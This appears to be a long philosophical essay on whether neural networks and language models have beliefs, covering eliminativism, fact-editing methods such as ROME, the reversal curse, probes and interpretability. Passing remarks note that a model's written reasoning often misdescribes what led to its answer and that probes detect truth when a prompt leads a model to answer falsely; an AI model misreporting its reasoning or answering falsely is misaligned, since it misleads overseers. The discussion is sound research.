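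They conclude that there are no beliefs, a view called eliminativism about belief. They recognize that a mistaken theory can still be about real things, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. But they think nothing in the network is similar enough to a belief to be one, so belief would turn out to be like phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning objects released.

The argument applies only if the best models of human memory are distributed, have hidden units with no clear individual meaning, and describe thinking itself rather than the machinery that implements it. Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether these conditions hold, and they point out that anyone who finds eliminativism absurd can use the argument against models that meet them.

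Their doubt is about the vehicle. They decide what the codes mean, so they don't question the contents. The problem of equivalent formulas is about content, and even a network with a separate node for every belief would leave open which of several such formulas a node stood for.

### How good an example it is

The codes make Network B a weaker illustration than it first appears. Every property code in the original sixteen propositions begins with two zeros, but the code for having eggs begins with two ones. The eight weights leading from those two input units therefore carry a signal only for "Fish have eggs". Ramsey and colleagues say it is senseless to ask which features of the network encode the added proposition, yet these weights affect no other answer in the set. Other weights also contribute to that answer, so these eight don't encode the proposition by themselves, and with a different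 code they would no longer affect only one answer.

The codes also allow a shortcut. Scales, fins and gills each switch on two property units; eggs switch on three; fur, paws and legs each switch on four; and fleas switch on six. A network could get all seventeen propositions right, and both of the new ones about cats, by answering "true" when either the animal is a fish or at least four property units are on, but not both. This is exclusive "or" again. Such a network would not distinguish dogs from cats, and it would have learned one rule rather than sixteen facts, so we shouldn't expect it to have a separate part for each fact. The reported answers don't show whether Networks A and B used the shortcut. If both did, they had a describable feature in common after all. A better test would use facts that no short rule can generate, such as where various people left their keys.

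Some critics, including Daniel Dennett, doubted that such networks could store thousands of propositions. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their thesis was only conditional. Language models have since made the critics' doubt hard to maintain.

### Beliefs as patterns or dispositions

Andy Clark replied that the networks seem unrelated only if we compare their weights. He relied on cluster analysis, which repeatedly groups the inputs that produce the most similar activations in the hidden units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had applied it to NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. The activations for vowels and consonants formed separate groups, and networks that started from different random weights produced similar groupings.

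This is good evidence that networks with different weights can have something in common, and researchers have since developed other ways to compare activations across networks. But a cluster is not a belief, because a network can have a pattern of hidden activity for a proposition without believing it. Network A has such a pattern for "Dogs have scales", which it classifies as false.

Ramsey and colleagues had considered a similar proposal. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and some critics suggested that this pattern is the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

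One way around this is to say that the stored belief is a disposition to produce the pattern, and that the pattern is the active thought. This is close to Chalmers's division between weights and activations. Ramsey and colleagues grant that dispositions last, but object that in a distributed network the dispositions behind different answers are functionally inseparable.

That may matter less than they suppose. In 1995, Paul Smolensky defended the view that theories of such networks can describe what believers of the same proposition share. The general idea is easy to illustrate. Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights and biases w when it receives the code x. By the standard used in training, every network of this design that stores "Dogs have fur" satisfies

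f(w, dogs have fur) > 0.9

This is a single condition, and both Network A and Network B meet it. Each further proposition adds another condition. A network can meet all of them without having a part for each, just as a town can be north of one river and east of another without a part for each fact. There are 73 numbers to adjust and only sixteen answers to preserve, so some change may well reverse one answer and keep the rest. That would be like losing a single belief. Researchers now try to edit single facts in language models.

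However, the condition describes only what the network does. It would support a psychology of belief only if networks that met it were also alike in other ways, such as in what they went on to infer.

### Which belief did the work

Clouseau's inference is harder to account for. Clark suggested that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and phones for help. They would not have phoned if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but they would still have phoned if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. This test doesn't require a separate inner part for each belief.

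Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), objects that Clark's test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau made his inference from the belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause. The objection is sound, but this is a familiar problem for theories of causation in general and would arise even if each belief had its own part of the brain.

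Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, use a small network as a counterexample to question the assumption that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else they encode is active too. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted. The network refutes Ramsey and colleagues only if the representations that act separately are distributed. If each representation has its own part of the network, it is not the kind of network Ramsey and colleagues had in mind.

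Network A cannot settle the matter because it doesn't make inferences in steps. A network that did could produce the pattern for "the train is out of service" on its way to "the butler is lying" without ever producing the pattern for the hotel. The belief about the train would then have been active and the belief about the hotel idle, even if the same weights stored both. This seems the best answer for beliefs that come to mind during reasoning. For beliefs that influence a conclusion without coming to mind, there may be no fact about which one produced it, and it isn't obvious that common sense requires one.

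### Whether belief needs a separate part

Egan points out that a representation can have effects without being a separate part. She compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though, she says, the chemical structure that realizes it probably has no special significance in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because a single-letter change in DNA causes the disease. A traffic jam is a better one, since it makes people late even though "traffic jam" is not a term in the laws of mechanics. But the comparison still doesn't explain how one belief can be idle while another that shares its weights is active.

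She also observes that people's beliefs aren't always gained or lost one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. Even theories on which the brain stores sentence-like symbols don't posit a separate symbol for every belief, so they treat many beliefs as dispositions. This weakens the contrast between those theories and Network A, which also lacks a separate state for each belief.

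Egan concludes that common sense includes the view that beliefs are causes, but no view about how the brain realizes them. Bogdan argues that common-sense psychology is a social practice of sharing information about people, not an early theory of the mind's inner design. Dennett holds that anything is a believer, "whatever its innards", if we can reliably and extensively predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

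Dennett's view seems to count too many things as believers. It would include a robot that looked up every response in an enormous table, and a body that Martians controlled remotely. Clark therefore adds that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must have conscious experiences. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, replies that his cat surely cannot make such judgements, but many in his family would insist it has beliefs.

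### The authors' later views

Stich came to doubt both the argument's premise about common sense and its conclusion. In 1994 he wrote that only empirical research can establish what ordinary people think beliefs are, and that philosophers, himself included, had been wrong to try to settle the question without it.

In 1991 he objected that even if common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, we can't conclude that there are none without a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If the word refers only to things that fit almost everything common sense says about beliefs, then a modest number of mistakes would mean that beliefs don't exist. By the same standard, much of what current science describes wouldn't exist either. William Lycan allows the word to refer to a real inner state that people have badly misunderstood. But on that view, it is hard to explain why "phlogiston" didn't refer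 to oxygen.

In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought the right theory of reference lay somewhere in between. Stich later came to think that when a theory is seriously mistaken, our judgements about reference don't settle what its terms refer to, so "there are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false. He added that even a definite answer would be uninteresting, since reference is only one of many ways to pair words with things, and stands out only because our intuitions favour it. This is a good reason not to rely much on the word "belief", but whether a network has separate parts for separate propositions does not depend on what that word refers to.

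Stich reports that Ramsey went further, suggesting that the notion of representation does not really help explain such networks. If so, there would be no vehicle to look for. Stich was unsure whether Ramsey was right, but he complained that supporters of these models rarely say what they mean by representation, or when in training it begins. If Network A's output for "Dogs have fur" was 0.6 halfway through training, it is unclear whether the network already stored the proposition, stored it to some degree or did not yet store it.

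## A language model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. It stores far more than Network A's sixteen propositions, and researchers can change a single fact without retraining the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one of the best-known methods for this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In their most famous example, they edited GPT-J so that it wrote as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. They set out to put a particular proposition into the network, so we can ask whether the network ended up with that proposition.

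### Finding a fact and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. Meng and colleagues looked for facts by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
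2. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction.
3. In the third, they add the same noise but restore the original activations at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, those activations matter to the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Layers of ordinary units contributed much more at that token than attention layers. They inferred that ordinary units in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence.

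They tested this with an editing method, ROME, which treats one matrix of weights, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The Eiffel Tower edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key k, which is the pattern of activation that the layer's units produce at the end of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over 50 random openings.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model predict "Rome" as the tower's location, while changing as little as possible what it predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a".
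3. Replace W with a matrix W′ that turns k into v.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

and C records how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Applied to k, W′ gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. Applied to another key k₂, it gives the old value plus Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk₂, which is small unless k₂ resembles k. The edit therefore mainly affects text that produces the key for the Eiffel Tower.

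Within such text, the edit affects much more than the original sentence. Meng and colleagues report that the edited model treats the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travelling to it from Berlin. They also edited GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

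These results don't show that the layer had stored the original fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited them at nine different layers. The layer where tracing located a fact did not predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Edits succeeded almost completely at every layer they tried except the last. Evidently, an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another.

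A later method, MEMIT, spreads an edit over several layers. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used it to make Gemma-2-2B say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They compared the model before and after the edit with a transcoder, a second network that redescribes the first one's activity in terms of more interpretable features. In the edits they examined, the features that changed included some for the history and geography of the old and new answers, not just for their names. On average over 500 edits, about 14% of the features active on the edited prompt gained more activity than the edit caused on prompts about other facts.

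This suggests that even a small edit has widespread effects. But the features that disappeared in the Eiffel Tower case were mostly at the last token and in later layers, so they may have more to do with preparing to write "Paris" than with storing a fact. The edit also made the transcoder a less accurate description of the model.

### Which proposition did the edit install?

The edited network might embody the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which is the obvious candidate. It might instead embody the equivalent proposition that Rome contains the Eiffel Tower, or a claim about language, that the words "Eiffel Tower" go with the word "Rome".

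Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, tried prompts that approach the fact from different directions, mostly on GPT-2:

| Prompt after the edit | How the model continued |
|---|---|
| How can I get to the Eiffel Tower? | with directions past the Colosseum |
| The famous tower in Rome is called the | Colosseum |
| The famous tower in Paris is called the | Eiffel Tower |

The last two prompts don't mention the Eiffel Tower, so they don't produce its key at the edited layer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction, and that changing both directions takes two edits.

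The edit's effect also depends on how a prompt refers to the subject. When Thibodeau edited a model to say that Jeff Bezos's mother tongue was French, it answered French whenever the prompt contained his name, but Spanish for "the founder of Amazon". A false claim about where cheese comes from carried over to some types of cheese, but not to the French word "fromage". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also found that ROME scored poorly on reversed statements and synonyms, and concluded that such edits look more like changes to patterns of words than to knowledge.

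The prompt about Rome is not a perfect test, because the Eiffel Tower could be in Rome without being the first famous tower people associate with the city. The continuation about Paris is harder to explain away, since it contradicts the edit. But a mere link between words would not explain the travel directions. The edit seems to have installed something between a word association and a belief that the tower is in Rome, which makes the model treat Rome as the tower's location when the tower's name comes up.

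### Learning "A is B" without learning "B is A"

This one-sidedness could be a side effect of changing weights by hand. But ordinary training produces it too, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse*. They made up facts about fictitious people, for instance that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first. A third set appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was then tested on new questions:

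| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the name had come first in training, the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one.

A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and its training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals. A third experiment trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models scored above 80% when the instructions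 put the question before the answer, and below 7% when they put the answer first.

GPT-4 has no trouble inferring "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the models can make the inference. They fail when they have to recall the fact from their weights.

How a model is trained makes a large difference to how well it does on reversal tasks. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained partly by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on one such task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved results by also training models on reversed text.

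Newer models still have this problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, released in 2025, in the standard way, and it scored close to 0% in reverse. Training it to restore hidden words raised its score to 45.0% on fictional celebrities and 16.7% on statements about nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the training never required it to restore the name that comes first in a fact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on only one direction does not learn the other.

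These results show that standard training still causes the problem, but they don't measure how often the leading models of 2026 get real facts wrong when asked about them in reverse. Those models' training data may state the facts in both orders, and the models can often write out intermediate steps before answering.

Even models that get a fact right in both directions may store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A linear classifier could not reliably distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and steps to certain other facts, although a fact and its reverse might be connected in a more complicated way.

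Two entries in memory are two vehicles, but they could still have the same content, as two maps of one coastline can. To conclude that their contents differ, we need a theory on which content depends on structure or use.

### A language of thought

Jerry Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis holds that thoughts consist of symbols in the brain, with a syntax like that of sentences, and that a thought's content depends on what the symbols mean and how they are arranged. So two equivalent formulas can be different thoughts if they are made of different symbols.

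Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), based their main argument for this view on what they called the systematicity of thought:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements.
3. A network whose states have no such parts could have one thought without the other, so it doesn't explain why people can have both.
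4. A network whose states do have such parts is just one way of building a language of thought.

Smolensky replied that his tensor products let a network have structured states without giving each symbol its own place. Swapping the positions of John and the girl changes the sum of the patterns, and so produces the other thought.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that John's symbol isn't really present in such a sum, so it can't have effects, even though a mathematician can recover it. This seems too strict, because a later layer of the network can also recover John's code and act on it. They also argued that tensor products make systematic thought possible without guaranteeing it. That is true, but symbols don't guarantee it either, since a system of symbols could have a rule against putting "the girl" first.

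Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument is about which thoughts someone can have, not which facts they can recall, so the reversal curse is not a failure of systematicity in their sense. The models can process a fact stated in either order when it is in the prompt. A brain that stored sentences could also recall facts in only one direction, if it indexed "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" under the tower but not under Rome.

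The hypothesis does not explain what gives the symbols their meanings. A causal link to the Eiffel Tower might explain why one symbol stands for it, but the symbol for "if" has no object in the world to be linked to.

### Content as a role in inference

According to conceptual-role semantics, which Ned Block defended in an influential 1986 paper, the content of a state depends on its role in reasoning. A symbol means "and" if the thinker uses it to combine A and B into one thought and can infer each from the result. Equivalent thoughts can therefore differ in content if they play different roles.

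This works well for logical words, but inferences alone don't rule out a different interpretation of the same states. Suppose one unit, when high, makes two others high. If a high unit means that the system accepts a sentence, the system infers A and infers B from "A and B". If it means that the system rejects a sentence, the system moves from rejecting "A or B" to rejecting both A and B, which is equally valid. Something besides the pattern of inferences, such as the effect on action, must determine whether a state is an acceptance or a rejection.

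A better-known objection is that conceptual-role semantics leads to holism, the view that the content of every thought depends on all of a thinker's other thoughts. Fodor and Ernest Lepore discussed it at length in *Holism* (1992). If every inference affects meaning, the Rome edit changed what the model means by "Eiffel Tower", because the model now connects the name with the Colosseum. The original and edited models would then mean different things by the name, so they wouldn't disagree about where the tower is. By the same reasoning, two people who disagree about anything could never share a thought.

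One reply is that only some inferences determine content. This is plausible for "and", where a few basic inferences seem to be enough. It is harder to say which beliefs about the Eiffel Tower are part of the meaning of its name, and Quine argued that there is no principled way to draw that line. Another reply is that two people's contents need only be similar, not identical. Fodor and Lepore objected that to compare two people's inferences, we must first know which of their thoughts are the same. Block himself proposed that content has two parts, a role in reasoning and a connection to the outside world. On this view, the two models could be connected to the same tower and disagree about where it is, even though the name plays a different role in each.

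The first reply seems enough for "if A then B" and "not A, or B", since they differ only in logical words. But under conceptual-role semantics, perhaps no English sentence expresses exactly what the edited state means, because that state leads to only some of the conclusions that people draw from "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

### Bound concepts

Some researchers have looked inside language models for the structure that these theories need. Suppose a prompt states that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. A list of the active concepts would not show who lives where. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) studied how models keep track of this. As Chalmers explains, they found that the activations for two things that belong together, such as Greg and Italy, have matching values in a part of the activation space that they call the binding subspace.

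Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used this to build propositional probes. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. Together they produce statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish text. The probes sometimes recovered the information in the text even when an instruction in the prompt led the model to give a false answer.

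This is good evidence that a language model's active states have parts that the model can recombine, in a form closer to Smolensky's than to a row of separate symbols. It does not show which of two equivalent propositions the model represents, because the researchers chose the relation LivesIn and could relabel the same pair as "Italy is home to Greg".

### Information about a board and a representation of it

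Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. They then trained probes that could detect from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on e4.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to determine whether the proposition is true. The list of moves also contains enough information to determine that e4 is black, since anyone with a board can replay the game, but the list doesn't represent e4 as black. Similarly, if one unit carries A and another carries B, the two together determine whether exactly one of A and B is true (their XOR). A linear probe can't read this off the two units for all four combinations, but a more powerful probe can, because it can compute XOR itself.

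To show that the network represents the board, we also need evidence that it uses the information. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that their probe read a square's tile as the other colour, and the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. This worked even for boards that could not occur in a real game. The network therefore seems to use these activations as a record of the board.

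Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked much better when they were trained to classify tiles as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Either description follows from the other once we know whose turn it is. This is some of the best evidence that a network's organization can fit one description of a fact better than another that carries the same information.

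But the two descriptions are not equivalent, because a black tile alternates with each move between belonging to the player about to move and belonging to the opponent. Researchers could therefore use probes to distinguish the descriptions. In Othello, "the tile on e4 is black" and "e4 is neither empty nor white" are always either both true or both false, so probes trained on them would have the same training labels.

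### Probes for truth

Other probes try to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's activations for sentences that they had labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) avoided labels by using pairs made up of a statement and its negation. Their probe gives the two sentences values p₁ and p₂ between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

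(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term pushes the values to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0, so the probe has to take a side.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticized both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They found that classifiers of the first kind often failed on negated sentences if they had been trained only on sentences without "not". They objected to the second method because many properties besides truth distinguish a statement from its negation, such as being what most people believe. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means true. Swapping the 0s and 1s of a probe with a perfect score gives another perfect score, so someone has to decide afterwards.

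In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for saying that a model represents something as true:

- Accuracy: the representation generally matches the truth in areas where we would expect the model to be well informed.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so that, for instance, the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true.
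- Uniformity: it works the same way across different subjects.
- Use: it affects what the model does.

The edited fact about the Eiffel Tower clearly meets the criterion of use. It does poorly on coherence, because the model places the tower in Rome or Paris depending on the prompt. One false fact is little evidence of accuracy or uniformity, because these criteria concern a model's representations in general.

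Even a perfect truth probe would not help us choose between equivalent propositions. If a model treated both "if A then B" and "not A, or B" as true, the probe would classify both as true, but this would not show whether the model had one belief or two.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers would like to go further and build a system for "thought logging", which would continuously record a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Recording everything would be impossible, so the log could be limited to active thoughts or to the most important ones.

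No current method comes close to this. Causal tracing and ordinary probes test one proposition at a time, and someone has to choose it in advance. Sparse auto-encoders, which redescribe a model's activations using a small selection from millions of features, can find things nobody was looking for, but what they find are concepts rather than whole propositions. For example, one study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge constantly when researchers amplified it. A model's written reasoning does contain whole sentences, but they often misdescribe or leave out what led to the answer.

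Chalmers considers several objections to his programme:

- AI systems may have no minds, and so no beliefs. He answers that we can define a broader kind of attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has a goal.
- Belief and desire may be the wrong concepts for AI. He accepts that we may need to refine or replace them, but thinks that any useful explanation will need something like goals and models of the world.
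- A description of the algorithm could predict everything the system does. He replies that people might not be able to understand it, and that it would miss general patterns and the reasons for an action.
- Content may depend on the system's surroundings. The log could then take those into account, or record only the part of the content that depends on what is inside the system.

The first answer is reasonable for engineers, but it addresses a different question from whether a network state is a thought.

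He also considers the objection that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. He replies that people make mistakes too, and that a model whose answer depends on the prompt may be in a state that Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. This describes the edited model well. A log entry reading only "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would lead readers to mispredict the model's answer to the question about the famous tower in Paris.

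The log would also need a rule for equivalent sentences, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome contains the Eiffel Tower". Either entry will do if content is coarse-grained, but if it is fine-grained, choosing the right one requires a theory of which structures and uses matter to content. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of this kind, but he hopes work on AI will help develop one.

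## Digit classifiers whose output labels can be recovered from their wiring

According to one family of theories, a state's content depends on its relations to the network's other states. Lässig, who has proposed this as a hypothesis about conscious experience, tested it in December 2025 on networks that recognize handwritten digits. Lässig scrambled the networks' output units, then tried to work out from the weights alone which unit stood for which digit.

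Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I when we know the representation R. For a particular representation r, this is

H(I | R = r) = −Σ p(i | r) log₂ p(i | r)

where the sum runs over the possible interpretations i. Two equally likely interpretations give an ambiguity of 1 bit, ten give about 3.32 bits, and a single certain one gives 0. On Lässig's view, a bit string is as ambiguous as a representation can be, and a conscious brain state must have little or no ambiguity.

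### Scrambling the output units

Each network had 784 input units (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), two hidden layers of 50 units, and ten output units (one for each digit). Lässig trained 1,000 networks in the standard way and 1,000 with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the hidden units at each training step. Another 1,000 stayed untrained. The two trained groups recognized digits almost equally well.

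The main test has four steps:

1. Shuffle the ten output units, so that their order gives no clue to their digits.
2. For each pair of units, compute the cosine similarity of their incoming weights. It is 1 if the two lists of 50 weights point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The results form a 10 × 10 matrix.
3. Average the matrices of five reference networks whose output units are in a known order.
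4. Try all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of the shuffled units, and choose the one whose matrix is closest to the reference.

An invented example with three units shows how this can work. Suppose that in the reference networks, the units for 4 and 9 have a cosine of 0.5, those for 4 and 1 have a cosine of 0.1, and those for 9 and 1 have a cosine of −0.2. If a scrambled network has the same three cosines, the unit in both the 0.5 pair and the 0.1 pair must be the one for 4. The other unit in the 0.5 pair is then 9, and the other unit in the 0.1 pair is 1. But if the cosines were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the units for 4 and 9 could trade places without changing the matrix of cosines.

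Lässig ran this search on ten test networks of each kind, and also trained a separate decoder network to name a unit's digit from the matrix:

| Training | Correct by matching | Correct by trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

Guessing would give 10%. In the dropout networks, the correct ordering fitted the reference clearly better than any other, whereas many wrong orderings fitted almost as well in the standard networks.

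The test needs the whole pattern of relations. The decoder did much worse when it received only the cosines between the unit being identified and the other nine, without the cosines among those nine. With only two output units, matching was right exactly half the time, which is chance, because the single cosine between them is the same in either order. Accuracy relative to chance rose with each unit added.

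Lässig also tried to locate input units, using a decoder to predict how far each unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. The R² was 0.844 for standard networks and 0.695 for dropout networks. An R² of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average. Dropout made input units harder to locate even though it made output units easier to identify, and Lässig doesn't explain why. Because the decoder predicted only distance from the centre, the test doesn't show whether the wiring distinguishes left from right.

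Lässig converts the better of these two scores into a reduction in ambiguity of at least 65.4%, but that percentage depends on measuring distance in standard deviations. If we measured it in pixels, the same predictions would give a reduction of about a third, because the entropy of a continuous quantity changes with the unit. The figures for the ten digits don't depend on a unit.

### What the matching recovers

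One could object that the reference networks are an external decoder, like the software that turns a bit string into a picture. Lässig answers that a file format is an arbitrary convention, whereas these decoders discover structure already in the networks. An ordering chosen at will could not be expected to fit. Matching also worked well when the test and reference networks had hidden layers of different sizes, which supports Lässig's answer.

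But finding structure in a network differs from finding its content. Deer tracks indicate deer without being beliefs about them. Networks trained on the same images develop similar weights, so someone who knows the usual pattern can infer which images a unit learned to respond to. If the reference networks had all learned ten other symbols that resembled one another in the same pattern as the digits, the same search would have assigned those symbols to the units.

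It is also doubtful that Lässig's measure describes an intrinsic property, because a network's score depends on the reference networks. The 38% for standard training reflects how much such networks differ from one another. We could change one network's score, without changing the network, by comparing it with others more like it. Lässig reports in an appendix that decoding works better for kinds of training that produce more similar output weights across networks.

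Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure H(I|R,C), where C is a known context that includes the type of data and what is to be decoded. Lässig hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer the context too. As evidence, a classifier used the output weights to identify whether a network had been trained on digits or clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. However, there were only two possibilities, both known in advance. A more general decoder would still have to be trained on networks whose contents somebody already knew.

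Even in a known context, the method recovers only a label, not a proposition. The unit labelled 3 might stand for "this is a 3" or "this is none of the other nine digits", which are true of exactly the same images in the data. The method also doesn't determine whether a high or a low output means yes. Reversing the sign of every weight into the output layer doesn't change the cosines, so the matrix would be the same if the lowest output marked the digit instead of the highest. Similarly, swapping true and false leaves the wiring of an AND unit unchanged.

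### Churchland's state spaces

Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that a network's activations represent meanings by their positions in a space with one dimension for each unit. On this view, two concepts are similar if their patterns of activation are close together. This would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognize a word faster after reading a related one.

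Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that positions can be compared only within the same space. Two brains have different numbers of neurons with different connections. To compare positions across them, we would first have to know which dimensions in one brain have the same meaning as dimensions in the other, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that only the distances between activations matter. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and gave the samples to different networks in four different codes. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of samples, about 196,000 distances per network, and correlated these lists across networks. The correlations were all above 0.87 between networks that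 used the same code. For three of the codes, they were also above 0.8 between networks that used different codes, although one of these codes correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two before training. The fourth code, based on the order of the samples in the data, gave somewhat lower values.

These results show that we can compare two networks without matching their units one by one. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that the dimensions of the networks' spaces are levels of activity in units, whereas the dimensions of a space of meanings would be properties such as redness or the width of a nose. Even a perfect method for finding similar states in different brains would therefore not show that those states have similar contents.

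They also asked Churchland what gives the dimensions their meanings. If a dimension means redness because red things cause activity along it, then the concept of a dog could get its content from dogs in the same way, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain that content. This seems to be their strongest point, because it applies however well the distances match.

Fodor and Lepore also object that similarity is too weak a relation for a theory of content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. To explain what someone does, we usually have to assume that they want the very thing they believe their action will bring about. Fodor and Lepore think that even logical equivalence is probably not enough for such explanations, so closeness in a space would certainly not be.

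Researchers have made comparable findings in brains. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* describes a team that used responses to black-and-white stimuli to align the activity of different people's brains, then tested whether information about colour carried over from one brain to another. It did, but Bannert, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that this does not show that red looks the same to two people.

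### One function, many arrangements

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that networks can do the same thing with different internal arrangements. Similar arrangements are therefore weaker evidence of shared content than they would be if networks that do the same thing had to have them. The paper starts with a network whose units only add up their weighted inputs, so that an input x produces the hidden activations W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change the hidden activations, but the output stays the same for every input because Q⁻¹ undoes Q.

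Suppose, for example, that two hidden units copy the two inputs, and that Q adds the second unit's activation to the first's:

| Input | Hidden activations before | Hidden activations after |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| c | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Before the change, c is at a distance of 1 from both a and b, while a and b are further from each other. Afterwards, b is at a distance of 1 from both a and c. On Churchland's view, the network now groups its concepts differently, even though its behavior is the same.

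Braun and colleagues also altered a network of ReLU units that recognized handwritten digits. They rearranged the hidden activations for 1,024 images so that a plot of them looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label.

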